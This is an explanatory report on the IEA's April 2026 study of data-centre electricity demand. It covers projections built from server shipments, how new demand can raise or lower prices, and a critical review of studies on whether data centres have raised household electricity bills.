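# Electricity prices, energy security and the economy in the IEA's April 2026 report on energy and AI

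## What the report is and how electricity gets its price

The International Energy Agency (IEA) published *Key Questions on Energy and AI* on 16 April 2026. The report covers data centres and what their electricity use means for prices, energy security and the economy. Data centres are buildings full of servers that store data and run software, including AI models. The report follows *Energy and AI*, the agency's first special report on the topic, from April 2025.

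Governments set up the IEA in 1974 to co-ordinate their response to major disruptions in oil supply. It still works on oil security, but according to its *Mission* page it now covers all fuels and technologies and advises governments on how to keep energy reliable, affordable and sustainable. It has 32 member countries.

The IEA gives several reasons for publishing a second report after only twelve months. AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps had become commonplace. Equipment shortages and permitting delays had got worse. AI companies had disclosed more data on how much energy each task takes. Public concern about electricity prices had also grown. Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand worldwide.

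The report consists of eleven questions in three parts. The first three questions cover how much electricity data centres will use and where. Questions four to eight cover supply: the design of data centres, power contracts, onsite power plants, financial markets and, in chapter eight, whether data centres are raising electricity prices. The last three cover what AI can do for the energy sector, what robotics means for industry, and what an AI-driven productivity boom would do to energy demand. Energy security has no chapter to itself, but chapter nine covers how AI could improve it, and the risks from strained supply chains come up in several other places.

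The acknowledgements name thirty outside reviewers. Some work for companies with a direct stake in the findings, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and the turbine maker GE Vernova. Craig Glazer reviewed drafts for PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid and the electricity markets in a part of the United States that includes northern Virginia's "Data Centre Alley". Other reviewers are analysts outside the big data-centre companies, such as Jonathan Koomey of Koomey Analytics, the consultant George Kamiya, and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a smaller AI company. The reviewers did not sign the conclusions, and the IEA states that the text gives the views of its own Secretariat. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, contributed more directly by supplying analysis and data for the chapter on productivity. One of them, Peter Gal,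 is also listed as a reviewer.

### The three claims

The IEA says that "with the right conditions, data centres do not necessarily raise electricity prices". It explains that new demand can trigger investment and push prices up where supply is already tight, but can make better use of existing plants and bring prices down where there is spare supply. The agency adds that data centres are large, concentrated and quick to build, and that they could raise prices in some places if governments and companies do nothing to prevent it.

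The IEA says that AI and energy security have become more closely linked. Trade restrictions have hit minerals and batteries that data centres need, orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and armed forces have targeted data centres in conflict zones. AI can help operators prevent grid failures, but it can also make cyberattacks easier and more powerful.

Third, the report claims that AI-driven growth would raise energy demand by less than it raises GDP. Much of the growth would come in knowledge-intensive services and in high-income countries, where energy use responds less to economic activity. The IEA estimates that this growth could leave world energy demand 1–4% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be, and it expects energy policy and technology to affect demand far more.

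### Power, energy and the parts of a bill

Power is the rate of electricity use at one moment, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Energy is power added up over time, so a load of 1 GW that runs for a thousand hours uses one terawatt-hour (TWh). A data centre that drew a steady 1 GW all year would use 8.76 TWh. The IEA puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh, an average of about 55 GW. Prices are usually per megawatt-hour (MWh), a millionth of a terawatt-hour. A price of $100/MWh equals 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill.

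*Household Energy Affordability*, another IEA report from 2026, divides that bill into three main parts. Energy supply costs cover building and running power plants, fuel, and the supplier's margin, and make up about half of the household bill on average across a sample of advanced economies. Network charges pay for the grid's long-distance transmission lines and local distribution wires, and usually come to 20–30%. The rest is taxes and levies, minus any subsidies, and ranges from nothing to as much as half of the bill, depending on the country.

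The wholesale price is what generators receive for their electricity, and the retail price is what households and firms pay, including network charges and taxes. In the European Union, the cost of generation, which the IEA uses as a stand-in for the wholesale price, averaged $130/MWh in 2024. Network charges and taxes added $180, bringing the retail price to $310. On those figures, a 10% rise in generation costs would raise the retail price by only about 4%. Network charges and taxes also make up more than half of the retail price in North America. In the Middle East and Southeast Asia, the retail price is often below the wholesale price because governments subsidise it.

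Wholesale prices change quickly, often with the price of gas. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price for all the others, and in Europe that plant often burns gas. Network charges change slowly because regulators set them and the costs behind them go back years. A new data centre can therefore affect a bill through both the wholesale market and the regulator's next decision on network charges.

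Planners size the system for its peak load, the highest demand in a period, which might last for a few hours on the hottest or coldest days of the year. Much of the equipment stands idle the rest of the time, but its owners still have to recover its cost. A system with a high load factor, meaning that average load is close to peak load, spreads that cost over more units of electricity.

Some regions also run a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants and other resources to be available in a future year. The grid operator forecasts peak demand, adds a safety margin, and buys enough capacity commitments to cover the total. The most expensive offer it needs normally sets the price for every winner, up to any cap in the rules. At $100 per megawatt per day, a 500-megawatt plant would collect about $18 million a year, in addition to its revenue from selling electricity. Electricity suppliers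 pay for this and pass the cost on to their customers. Because the auction uses a forecast, unbuilt data centres can add to today's bills. PJM has a capacity market, while the main grid in Texas relies instead on very high wholesale prices in hours of scarcity to make new plants worth building.

### Why new demand can lower or raise the average price

In an invented example, an electricity system sells 100 TWh a year. It pays $6 billion a year in fixed costs for plants and grids, however much it sells, plus running costs of $40 for each MWh, mostly for fuel. Running costs come to $4 billion a year and total costs to $10 billion, so customers pay $100/MWh on average. A group of new data centres then uses another 10 TWh a year.

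| Case | Fixed costs | Running costs | Sales | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 100 TWh | $100/MWh |
| 10 TWh more, no new plant | $6.0 billion | $4.4 billion | 110 TWh | about $94.5/MWh |
| 10 TWh more, $600 million of new fixed costs | $6.6 billion | $4.4 billion | 110 TWh | $100/MWh |
| 10 TWh more, $1.2 billion of new fixed costs | $7.2 billion | $4.4 billion | 110 TWh | about $105.5/MWh |

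If the existing plants and lines can carry the extra load, the average price falls by more than 5% for everyone, because the same $6 billion is spread over more sales. If the system has to spend an extra $1.2 billion a year on new plants and lines, the average price rises by about as much. It stays the same if the extra spending is $600 million a year.

The average price is *F*/*Q* + *v*, where *F* is fixed costs, *Q* is sales and *v* is the running cost per MWh. New demand lowers the average when the new fixed costs per new MWh are less than *F*/*Q*, the fixed costs per MWh that customers already pay. In the example, *F*/*Q* is $60. Spending $1.2 billion a year to serve 10 TWh of new demand adds fixed costs of $120 per new MWh, which is twice that threshold.

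The IEA puts the cost of recovering capital spent on generators and networks at around 40–60% of total system costs, so the example's 60% share of fixed costs is at the top of the range. With a 40% share and the same starting price of $100, the extra demand would lower the average only to about $96.4, and the break-even would drop to $400 million.

Which row of the table applies depends on when the electricity is used. Ten TWh spread evenly over the year is a constant load of about 1.1 GW, so the system needs about that much spare capacity at the peak hour. Spare capacity in the middle of the night doesn't help. Data centres tend to run steadily, which makes good use of power plants over the year. They can still force new construction if there is already little spare capacity at the peak, unless they agree to draw less from the grid in those hours.

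The example also assumes that running costs stay at $40, which is optimistic. According to the IEA, fast-growing demand can make expensive plants run more often in the short term, and clusters of data centres can overload nearby transmission lines. In a wholesale market, if the last plant needed to meet demand is more expensive, the price rises for all the electricity traded in that hour, including what existing customers buy.

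Demand may also be lower than expected. Data centres fill up with servers gradually, and their operators often reserve larger grid connections than they need at first. If the system spends the $1.2 billion but the data centres use 5 TWh instead of 10, the average price is about $108.6/MWh, higher than in any row of the table.

An average price also doesn't show how costs are divided among customers. In the last row, the new data centres add $1.6 billion a year in costs, including the fuel for their own electricity. At a uniform price of $105.5/MWh, they pay about $1.05 billion and existing customers cover the remaining $545 million or so. A regulator could instead charge the data centres the full $1.6 billion, or $160/MWh, and keep everyone else's price at $100/MWh. Economists call rules like this cost allocation, and they are among the measures the IEA wants governments to use.

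The IEA applies the same reasoning to grids in general. If governments keep to their stated policies, it expects annual global grid spending to grow from $390 billion to around $730 billion by 2035. It argues that this need not make electricity more expensive, since demand will also grow, but it sees clear risks if the investment comes late or in the wrong places.

### Affordability, energy security and prices since 2019

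The IEA has no single measure of affordability. Most often it uses the share of income that households spend on energy, including car fuel. In 2024 the median household in Europe spent around 10%. Across advanced economies, the poorest tenth of households spent 22%. More than 120 million households in those countries spend over 10% of their income on home energy alone.

This kind of measure misses people who leave the heating off to save money. The IEA therefore looks at four signs of trouble in the European Union: high spending, unusually low spending, unpaid bills, and being unable to keep the home warm. About 40% of the EU's population shows at least one of these signs, and very few people show all four. In chapter eight of *Key Questions*, the agency uses a much simpler measure, comparing the residential electricity price with general inflation. This shows whether electricity has become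 more expensive relative to other goods and services, but not whether a particular family can afford it.

The IEA's *Emergency response and energy security* page defines energy security as "the uninterrupted availability of energy sources at an affordable price". Long-term security depends mostly on timely investment, and short-term security on how well the energy system can react to sudden changes in supply or demand. Because the definition includes an affordable price, the claims about prices and security overlap. For example, a turbine shortage that delays a power plant is a security problem, and it may raise prices a few years later.

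Data centres became a political issue when households were already paying more for electricity. The IEA reports that residential electricity prices rose faster than inflation between January 2019 and December 2025 in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. Its chart also covers a fifth market, Japan, which it does not list among those where prices outpaced inflation.

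According to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*, part of its *Electricity 2026* report, household electricity prices in the European Union rose by 36% over the years up to 2024, while inflation was 22% and the earnings of a two-income couple with two children grew by 25%. In the United States, prices rose by 26%, and inflation and the couple's earnings both by 23%. After inflation, prices rose by about 11% in the European Union and about 2% in the United States. *Household Energy Affordability* gives a smaller European increase before inflation, around 30%, but nearly the same increase after inflation, 10%. So American complaints about electricity prices, at least up to 2024, were largely about the general cost of living.

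US electricity prices rose again in 2025. The IEA lists more expensive natural gas, growing electricity demand and spending on the grid among the causes, but does not estimate how much each contributed. In many other countries, prices held steady or fell slightly that year. Across a group of countries and regions, the IEA attributes about 20% of the increase in household prices since 2019 to network charges and most of the rest to energy supply costs, which rose sharply when Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe and invaded Ukraine.

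Households cannot easily use less electricity when prices rise, because much of it goes on lighting, refrigeration and cooking, so higher prices mostly lead to higher bills. They affect poorer households more, because electricity makes up a larger share of the energy those households use. Fuel costs were still adding pressure in mid-2026. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reported then that the war in the Middle East had disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions.

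## Demand projections built from server shipments

No meter records how much electricity data centres use worldwide, so the IEA estimates it from the equipment inside them. Its model follows a method that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed over two decades. The main input is the number of servers shipped each year. The market research firm IDC supplies shipment figures and forecasts, which the IEA checks against data from other analysts, including Omdia and SemiAnalysis. The IEA then estimates how many servers are in use by combining yearly shipments with assumptions about how long servers last. Finally, it adds storage drives and the network equipment inside the buildings.

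### From one server to 485 TWh

The average power draw of a server is

(*P*max − *P*idle) × *u* + *P*idle

where *P*max is the most the server draws in operation, *P*idle is what it draws when it is doing no useful work, and *u* is its utilisation rate, between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the result by the building's power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity used by the whole data centre divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. The difference between the two goes mostly on cooling and on losses in the power supply.

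Suppose a server draws at most 10 kW, 3 kW when idle, and has a utilisation rate of 0.6. Its average draw is (10 − 3) × 0.6 + 3 = 7.2 kW. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the data centre needs 8.64 kW to run it, or about 76 MWh over a year.

Because servers draw power even when idle, consumption falls proportionally less than utilisation. If *u* fell by a third, to 0.4, yearly consumption would fall by only about a fifth, to 61 MWh. Consumption also depends on the building's power usage effectiveness, which is 1.1 to 1.2 at the best large sites but more often 1.5 to 1.7 at older sites and those that companies run for themselves. At 1.6, the same server would need about 101 MWh.

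The model estimates that computing equipment in the world's data centres used 352 TWh in 2025. Multiplying this by an average power usage effectiveness of 1.38 gives total consumption of 485 TWh. For 2030, 732 TWh multiplied by 1.29 gives about 945 TWh. If the 2030 ratio were still 1.38, the total would be about 1,010 TWh. More efficient buildings therefore save about 65 TWh, slightly less than the increase in the whole sector's consumption in 2025.

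### The four cases

Data centres' electricity consumption rose by 17% in 2025, from 416 TWh the year before. Consumption at AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of servers built around specialised AI chips, rose by 50%. The sector as a whole had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its 2025 report.

In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, data centres' electricity consumption nearly doubles to about 945 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's total. Consumption at AI-focused data centres more than triples to about 465 TWh, which implies that they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025 and will account for about two-thirds of the growth. Yearly shipments of AI chips rise by a factor of only 2.2 over the same period. Consumption can grow faster than shipments because it depends on all the servers in use, including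 those shipped in earlier years.

| Case | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

In the Lift-Off Case, people and companies adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and grid operators gradually clear the bottlenecks. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, AI companies struggle to earn back their investment, and local constraints delay construction. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for digital services as the Base Case, but companies meet it with less electricity, for example by using smaller AI models where those are good enough.

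The IEA describes the 2035 figures as exploratory. One chapter of its report gives their range as 700 to 1,700 TWh, but the lowest case in the data tables is 942 TWh. The 700 TWh figure may be left over from the 2025 edition.

The Base Case for 2030 has hardly changed in a year. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), a newspaper report on the first edition, gave the same figure of 945 TWh. The 2025 edition's high case, Lift-Off, had consumption tripling by 2030, which would be around 1,250 TWh. The high case is now about a fifth lower.

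The top of the 2030 range looks rather low. If consumption kept growing at its 2025 rate of 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, more than in the Lift-Off Case. All four cases therefore assume that growth slows. That may well be right, since growing by the same percentage requires more new buildings each year, but the range doesn't include a continuation of the latest trend.

The High Efficiency Case is also narrower than its description suggests. It saves 77 TWh in 2030 compared with the Base Case, and the net saving comes entirely from small, inefficient enterprise data centres, which companies and institutions run for their own use. In the data tables, these sites use 106 TWh less than in the Base Case, while the larger commercial sites use slightly more. The case therefore gives little indication of what would happen if the big AI sites needed much less electricity than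 expected.

### Why more spending did not raise the Base Case

Tech companies plan to spend far more on data centres in 2026 than in 2025. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. The IEA still left its 2030 projection almost unchanged, because it expects the supply of equipment and grid connections to limit growth over the next few years.

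The tightest shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose roughly tenfold, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027.

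Analysts cited by the agency estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. That is broadly in line with the Base Case, in which about 20 GW a year is being added by 2030. A company with a bigger budget can outbid its rivals for memory, but until the new factories open, higher bids mainly change who gets the servers and what they cost.

Transformers take two to three years to deliver and gas turbines around five. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025.

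This is a good argument against a sharp rise in the forecast for 2027. It is weaker for 2030, because by then new chip factories could have been running for two years. From 2028 onwards, the argument relies more on grid connections staying slow and on developers failing to get around them with their own power plants. The IEA expects the physical limits to ease after 2030 and says that consumption could then exceed its projections.

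### What a connection queue measures

Forecasts based on the projects developers have proposed can be much higher. A connection queue is the list of projects waiting for approval to join the grid. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had 63 GW of large loads in its queue in December 2024, about three-quarters of them data centres. The queue reached 130 GW four months later and over 230 GW by January 2026. The record demand on ERCOT's grid is 85 GW.

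Data centres accounted for about 160 GW of connection requests to ERCOT in early 2026. In the IEA's Base Case, the entire United States adds 48 GW of data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030. If that projection is roughly right, most of the Texan requests will not become data centres this decade. Some requests are speculative, and developers who have not settled on a site can apply in several places and build in only one.

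Other places have similar queues. Developers in Alberta, Canada, asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator set a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution. In the Base Case, all of Europe has only 27 GW of data-centre capacity in 2030.

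Texas also has a queue of power projects waiting for a grid connection. It includes 225 GW of wind and solar and 57 GW of gas plants, and battery storage is the largest single technology in it. Developers will not build all of these projects either, so subtracting one queue from the other doesn't show whether Texas will run short of electricity.

Satellite images are better evidence of what companies are building. The IEA used them to follow 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW each. Their combined capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW. The agency estimates capacity from completed floor space, so this figure may include halls still waiting for servers or power.

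### Why a small global share can still affect prices

The IEA puts data centres' share of world electricity demand in 2025 at 1.5% in one chapter and 1.7% in another. The higher figure fits the agency's other data better. Its mid-2026 electricity market update, summarised in a press release, put world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, and the 485 TWh used by data centres is 1.7% of that.

Either number is small, but there is no world market for electricity, so prices depend on the power plants and lines that serve each region. Where data centres cluster, they use as much as 20–30% of the electricity. If their consumption grows by 17% in a year, it adds about 0.3% to total demand where they use 1.7% of the electricity, but more than 4% where they use 25%. A region with that much growth may need new plants and lines within a few years.

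Clusters are likely to get bigger. The IEA defines a cluster as a group of data centres with a combined capacity of at least 500 MW within a radius of 100 km. About 60% of the world's data centre capacity is in clusters today. The share would rise to over 65% if companies finish everything under construction, and to more than 70% if they also build everything they have announced. In northern Virginia, nearly all planned projects are in or next to the existing cluster. Texas will get mostly new clusters, around cities such as Dallas and San Antonio and near energy sources. Planned projects in Europe are more spread out.

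AI data centres have so far stayed fairly close to cities, although some people expected them to move to remote areas because training a model doesn't require being near its users. Of the 21 large American sites, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many of them will eventually draw far more power than that city.

### Energy per query and what companies do not disclose

Another way to estimate AI's electricity use is to multiply the number of queries by the energy each one takes. Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in 2025. OpenAI reported an average of 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query, and Microsoft researchers independently estimated the same figure for very large models.

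The IEA assumes a higher figure of 1 Wh per query, to allow for some heavier tasks, and 10 billion queries a day. That is about as many as all internet searches worldwide and four times the number of prompts ChatGPT received daily in mid-2025. Ten billion such queries would use 10 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 3.6 TWh a year, which is less than 1% of what data centres use now.

Ordinary chatbot questions cannot account for the tens of gigawatts of new capacity that companies want. Most of it must be for other uses, such as training models, generating video, or running AI agents that work through a task in many steps. The companies that published figures for energy per query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity among these uses, or how energy per query will change as agents become common.

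The IEA estimates that a short text answer from a medium-sized model takes about 0.05 Wh of electricity in the AI chips, while a moderately complex agent task with step-by-step reasoning takes about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much. The agency gives the agent figure only as an order of magnitude. At 50 Wh each, 10 billion agent tasks a day would use over 180 TWh a year in the chips alone, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

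Efficiency is improving quickly at the same time. Google reported a 33-fold drop in energy per prompt over the twelve months to May 2025, and leading AI chips do 30–40% more computation per watt each year. Efficiency gains also encourage people to use AI more, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Because the number and type of tasks are changing so fast, people outside the companies would probably struggle to forecast electricity use from queries alone. Counting servers avoids this problem because analysts can estimate a server's power draw without knowing what tasks it is running.

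### Other projections and the limits of the method

The IEA kept its central projection in its later 2026 publications. In slides from June, it repeated that the outlook to 2030 was close to the 2025 trajectory. On 19 November it published its annual *World Energy Outlook*, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported much the same growth as in April. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), reported that the agency now tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite, that capacity had grown tenfold in two years, and that fewer than 100 such projects would need 50 GW in total. By these figures, the largest sites are being built very fast, but the agency still expects the sector's total consumption only to double.

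The projection for US data centres is consistent with the IEA's forecast for total US electricity consumption. In the Base Case, data centre consumption rises from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030, or by about 40 TWh a year. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA expects total US consumption to rise by close to 2% a year until 2030. On a total of a little over 4,000 TWh, that is 80 to 90 TWh a year, so data centres would account for nearly half of the growth. Since both forecasts come from the same agency, their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right.

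The European Commission wants to triple the European Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but in the Base Case, capacity in Europe as a whole rises by only about 60% between 2025 and 2030. The gap is much wider in the Middle East, where developers have proposed almost 10 GW and the IEA projects an increase from 0.4 GW to 0.7 GW. A single gigawatt-scale project finished on time would far exceed the increase projected for the whole region.

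The model is weak at projecting regional demand because shipment data show how many servers manufacturers sell but much less about where those servers will end up. The agency divides the world total among regions using IDC's regional sales data, the size of local data-centre markets and an index of how digitalised each economy is. All three increase the share given to places that already have data centres. The world total is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one region, although electricity prices depend on the region.

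The method can also overestimate electricity use when companies have bought servers but cannot yet switch them on. If a grid connection is late, for example, the servers may be in a warehouse or an unpowered hall. Utilisation and idle power are also uncertain. The IEA bases both on American estimates and applies them worldwide.

More efficient AI software is also hard to account for with this method. If a new version of an AI model needs a tenth of the energy per answer, a busy server will draw about as much power as before and give ten times as many answers. Electricity use falls only if companies buy fewer servers or leave more of them idle. The agency's projections would reflect this once the shipment forecasts changed, which could be a year or more after the software did. Because those forecasts cover only about five years, the projections for 2035 depend much more on the agency's own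 assumptions.

Even the growth figure for 2025 is partly modelled. The IEA says the 17% increase was in line with its projections, but when it published the report, the large tech companies had not yet released their own consumption data for that year. In 2024, four of the biggest hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, together used 110 TWh, about a quarter of the sector's total. The agency had to derive Amazon's share from the company's water-use figures.

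The projections give annual electricity use, not demand during peak hours, which determines how many power plants and lines a region needs.

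## Studies of past electricity prices

Most tests of whether data centres have raised electricity prices compare places where demand grew quickly with places where it did not. The simplest is a chart in chapter eight of *Key Questions* that plots the change in total electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 against the change in retail prices after inflation, for American states, EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The IEA found no clear link. American states with faster-growing demand generally did not have larger price increases, and in the European Union prices often rose while demand was flat or falling.

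The IEA calls the chart "descriptive only" because it doesn't account for fuel prices, taxes, subsidies, network charges or the energy crisis of 2022. State and national averages can also hide price increases near a cluster of data centres. Cause and effect may even be reversed, since high prices may have led European customers to use less electricity. The chart is good evidence against the idea that more demand always means higher prices, but it can't show what prices would have been without the data centres.

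### Demand growth in 48 American states

For the United States, the IEA also relies on *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at or with the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the US Department of Energy paid for the study. They estimated how much of the change in each state's average retail price between 2019 and 2024, after inflation, could be explained by eight factors, including growth in demand, rooftop solar, state requirements for renewable energy, and dependence on natural gas.

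With the other factors held constant, 10% more demand was associated with a price 0.6 cents/kWh lower, about 5% of the average American price. That is close to the fall of about 5.5% in the earlier invented example, where existing plants and lines had room for 10% more demand. The study's explanation is also similar. Much of the recent spending on grids went to repairing or replacing old equipment, and a utility has to recover that money whether or not its sales grow.

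The largest price increases had other causes. California's average price rose by 6.2 cents/kWh, more than twice the increase in any other state, mostly because of wildfires. State renewable energy requirements added about 0.4 cents/kWh in the states that needed new supply to meet them. About three-quarters of the growth in wind and solar came from large farms built for other reasons, and these did not noticeably raise prices.

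The study has only 48 observations, one for each state in the contiguous United States. It repeats the analysis for four earlier, overlapping five-year periods. Demand growth was associated with lower prices in all five periods, but the result was statistically significant in only three. The study measures growth in total electricity use, so the result applies to data centres only to the extent that they affect prices in the same way as other customers.

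For households alone, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Commercial customers led the growth in demand, and Wiser and colleagues write that the rules for dividing costs have tended to benefit large customers. New demand could therefore have lowered average prices while households gained little.

### The selection problem

Developers consider electricity prices when they choose where to build, which makes simple comparisons between states unreliable. Suppose prices were going to fall by 5% in one state because of cheap new power plants and rise by 5% in another because of wildfire costs. Developers expect this and build in the first state, where their data centres push prices up by 2%. Prices there end up about 3% lower, while prices in the other state rise by 5%. The data centres appear to have lowered prices by about 8%, although they raised them by 2%.

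Economists call this selection bias. A researcher can remove part of it by giving each state its own baseline, known as a state fixed effect, so that lasting differences between states don't affect the estimate. This doesn't help if developers respond to changes they expect, as in the example.

The bias could also go in the other direction, making data centres seem to raise prices when they had merely gone to places where prices were already rising. Developers often care more about a quick connection than about the price of electricity. A utility that connects customers quickly may have spent more on staff and equipment, and may charge more as a result.

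### The 1947 highway plan as an instrument

If a government assigned data centres to states at random, researchers could compare electricity prices in states that got more of them with prices in states that got fewer. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a substitute for random assignment. It must affect how many data centres a state gets but not affect electricity prices in any other way. Researchers first use the instrument to predict each state's data-centre capacity and then test whether states with more predicted capacity have higher or lower prices.

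Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, used the length of the interstate highways that the US government planned in each state in 1947. Companies later laid long-distance fibre-optic cables along these highways, and data centres need fast fibre connections. The planners knew nothing about electricity prices in the 2020s. Highways also affect population and economic activity, so the authors controlled for both.

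Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electricity companies, which generally benefit from selling more electricity. The third, Bistline, works at Watershed, which makes software that companies use to track their emissions.

The analysis covers 48 states from 2015 to 2024, in which time developers added 21.3 GW of data-centre capacity, not counting cryptocurrency sites. In simplified form, the authors estimated

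ln *R* = *a* ln *S* + *b* ln *D* + controls

where *R* is utilities' revenue from households, *S* is the electricity they sold to households, and *D* is the data-centre capacity added so far. (The authors replaced ln *D* with a similar function that can handle zeros.) With sales held fixed, any change in revenue is a change in the average price, so *b* shows how the price responds to data centres.

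Their preferred estimate of *b* is −0.035. If capacity grows by 10%, household prices fall by a little over 0.3%, which the authors round up to 0.4%. They also report a fall of 3.5% for each doubling of capacity, but a doubling adds only 0.69 to the logarithm, so the fall should be about 2.4%. They conclude that data centres lowered the average household's price by 6% from 2019 to 2024.

The instrument is not very convincing as a basis for these numbers:

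- **It predicts capacity poorly.** The usual measure of an instrument's strength, the F statistic, is 7.9 here, below the common threshold of 10. The authors used a test that allows for this, and it still points to a fall in prices. But the plausible range for *b* is wide, from −0.121 to −0.014.
- **It never changes.** Each state has a single figure for planned highways, so the authors can't use the instrument together with state fixed effects. They give each of 16 regions a baseline instead and compare states within a region. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each a region of their own, so differences in highway length provide no comparison for them.
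- **Highways may be linked to prices in other ways.** A state with long highways for its population is often large and thinly populated, which affects both the cost of delivering electricity and the space for cheap wind and solar farms. The authors did not control for land area. They also did not check whether states with long highways already had lower prices before the data centres arrived.

The instrument also moved the estimate in an unexpected direction, towards a price decrease. Without it, the same comparison within regions gives an estimate of only −0.001. If developers mainly choose places with cheap electricity, this simple estimate should make data centres look better than they are, and correcting it should move it towards a price increase. The opposite shift is possible if developers prefer places where prices are rising, but Watten and colleagues call their explanation for this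 speculative.

The 6% figure is also too large for the mechanism that the authors propose. They calculate that 10% more demand should lower average prices by about 5% if the system has spare capacity. Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, and their consumption had roughly doubled since 2019. Spreading fixed costs over the extra sales would therefore have lowered prices by just over 1%. Even if companies had built every data centre since 2019, the fall would have been only a little over 2%. Cheaper new power plants could have lowered prices further, but probably not by enough to reach 6%.

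The authors' other estimates are smaller. When they used only the years 2019 to 2024, *b* was −0.017, which would reduce the 6% to about 2.7%. When they compared changes from one year to the next, they found no effect, with a narrow margin of error. They suggest the benefits take time to appear.

Watten and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that data centres had not raised average household prices at the state level by 2024. Their evidence that data centres lowered prices, and by how much, is much weaker. They find that household prices fell more than commercial and industrial prices, whereas the Berkeley Lab study found that the benefit was weaker for households.

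### Counties before and after a data centre

State averages could hide price increases in the places where companies build data centers. *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* (2026), by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, looks at counties. According to Georgia Tech, where Yue teaches, they combined data on individual sites with county statistics on jobs, wages, businesses and electricity prices.

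They used a method called difference-in-differences. If the price rises by 6% in a county after its first data centre opens, and by 5% over the same period in counties without one, the estimated effect is one percentage point. The method assumes that prices in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue and Zeng found a slight average rise in electricity prices in a subset of counties. The consultancy E3 produced the review, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for it and reviewed it before publication. Beer and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence so far that other customers are subsidising data centres, but several of the analyses they cite are E3's own. They also acknowledge that many existing studies show only correlations.

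Comparing counties may miss part of a data centre's effect on electricity prices, because a utility often serves several counties and charges the same rates in all of them. If a data centre raises the utility's costs, prices may rise equally in the neighbouring counties used for comparison. The method could also overstate the effect if companies build data centres in fast-growing counties where prices are rising anyway.

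Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to solve the selection problem at county level. They compared changes between 1995 and four later years, the last of them 2020. One instrument combines a county's distance from the nearest long-haul fibre node with the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The other combines the county's share of the US urban college population in 1980 with the growth of data-centre revenue in the rest of the world. They assume that growth abroad reflects worldwide demand for computing and is unrelated to electricity prices in a particular American county.

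They found that data centres raised county electricity prices over all four periods. The estimate for 2020 is an increase of 0.009 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of data-centre revenue. They treat this as a 0.9% increase, but the units look wrong. That reading would also mean that the average county's price rose by only 3.8% in 25 years, while the average US price rose by about half. The numbers make more sense as dollars per kilowatt-hour, which would make the effect a substantial 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

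However, when the authors compare only counties in the same state, the estimate drops to 0.001 and is no longer statistically significant. The original result may therefore come from other differences between states. For example, states with good fibre networks and many colleges may also have had more expensive energy policies. But if data centres raise prices for everyone in a state, comparing counties within that state can't reveal the increase.

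### From local wholesale prices to household bills

Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California traced the effect of new data centres from the wholesale market to household bills. The university's Zage Business of Energy Initiative published their study in 2026. Hiatt also co-wrote a summary, *Rising Electricity Rates*, for the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a think tank that blames rising prices on policies favouring wind and solar.

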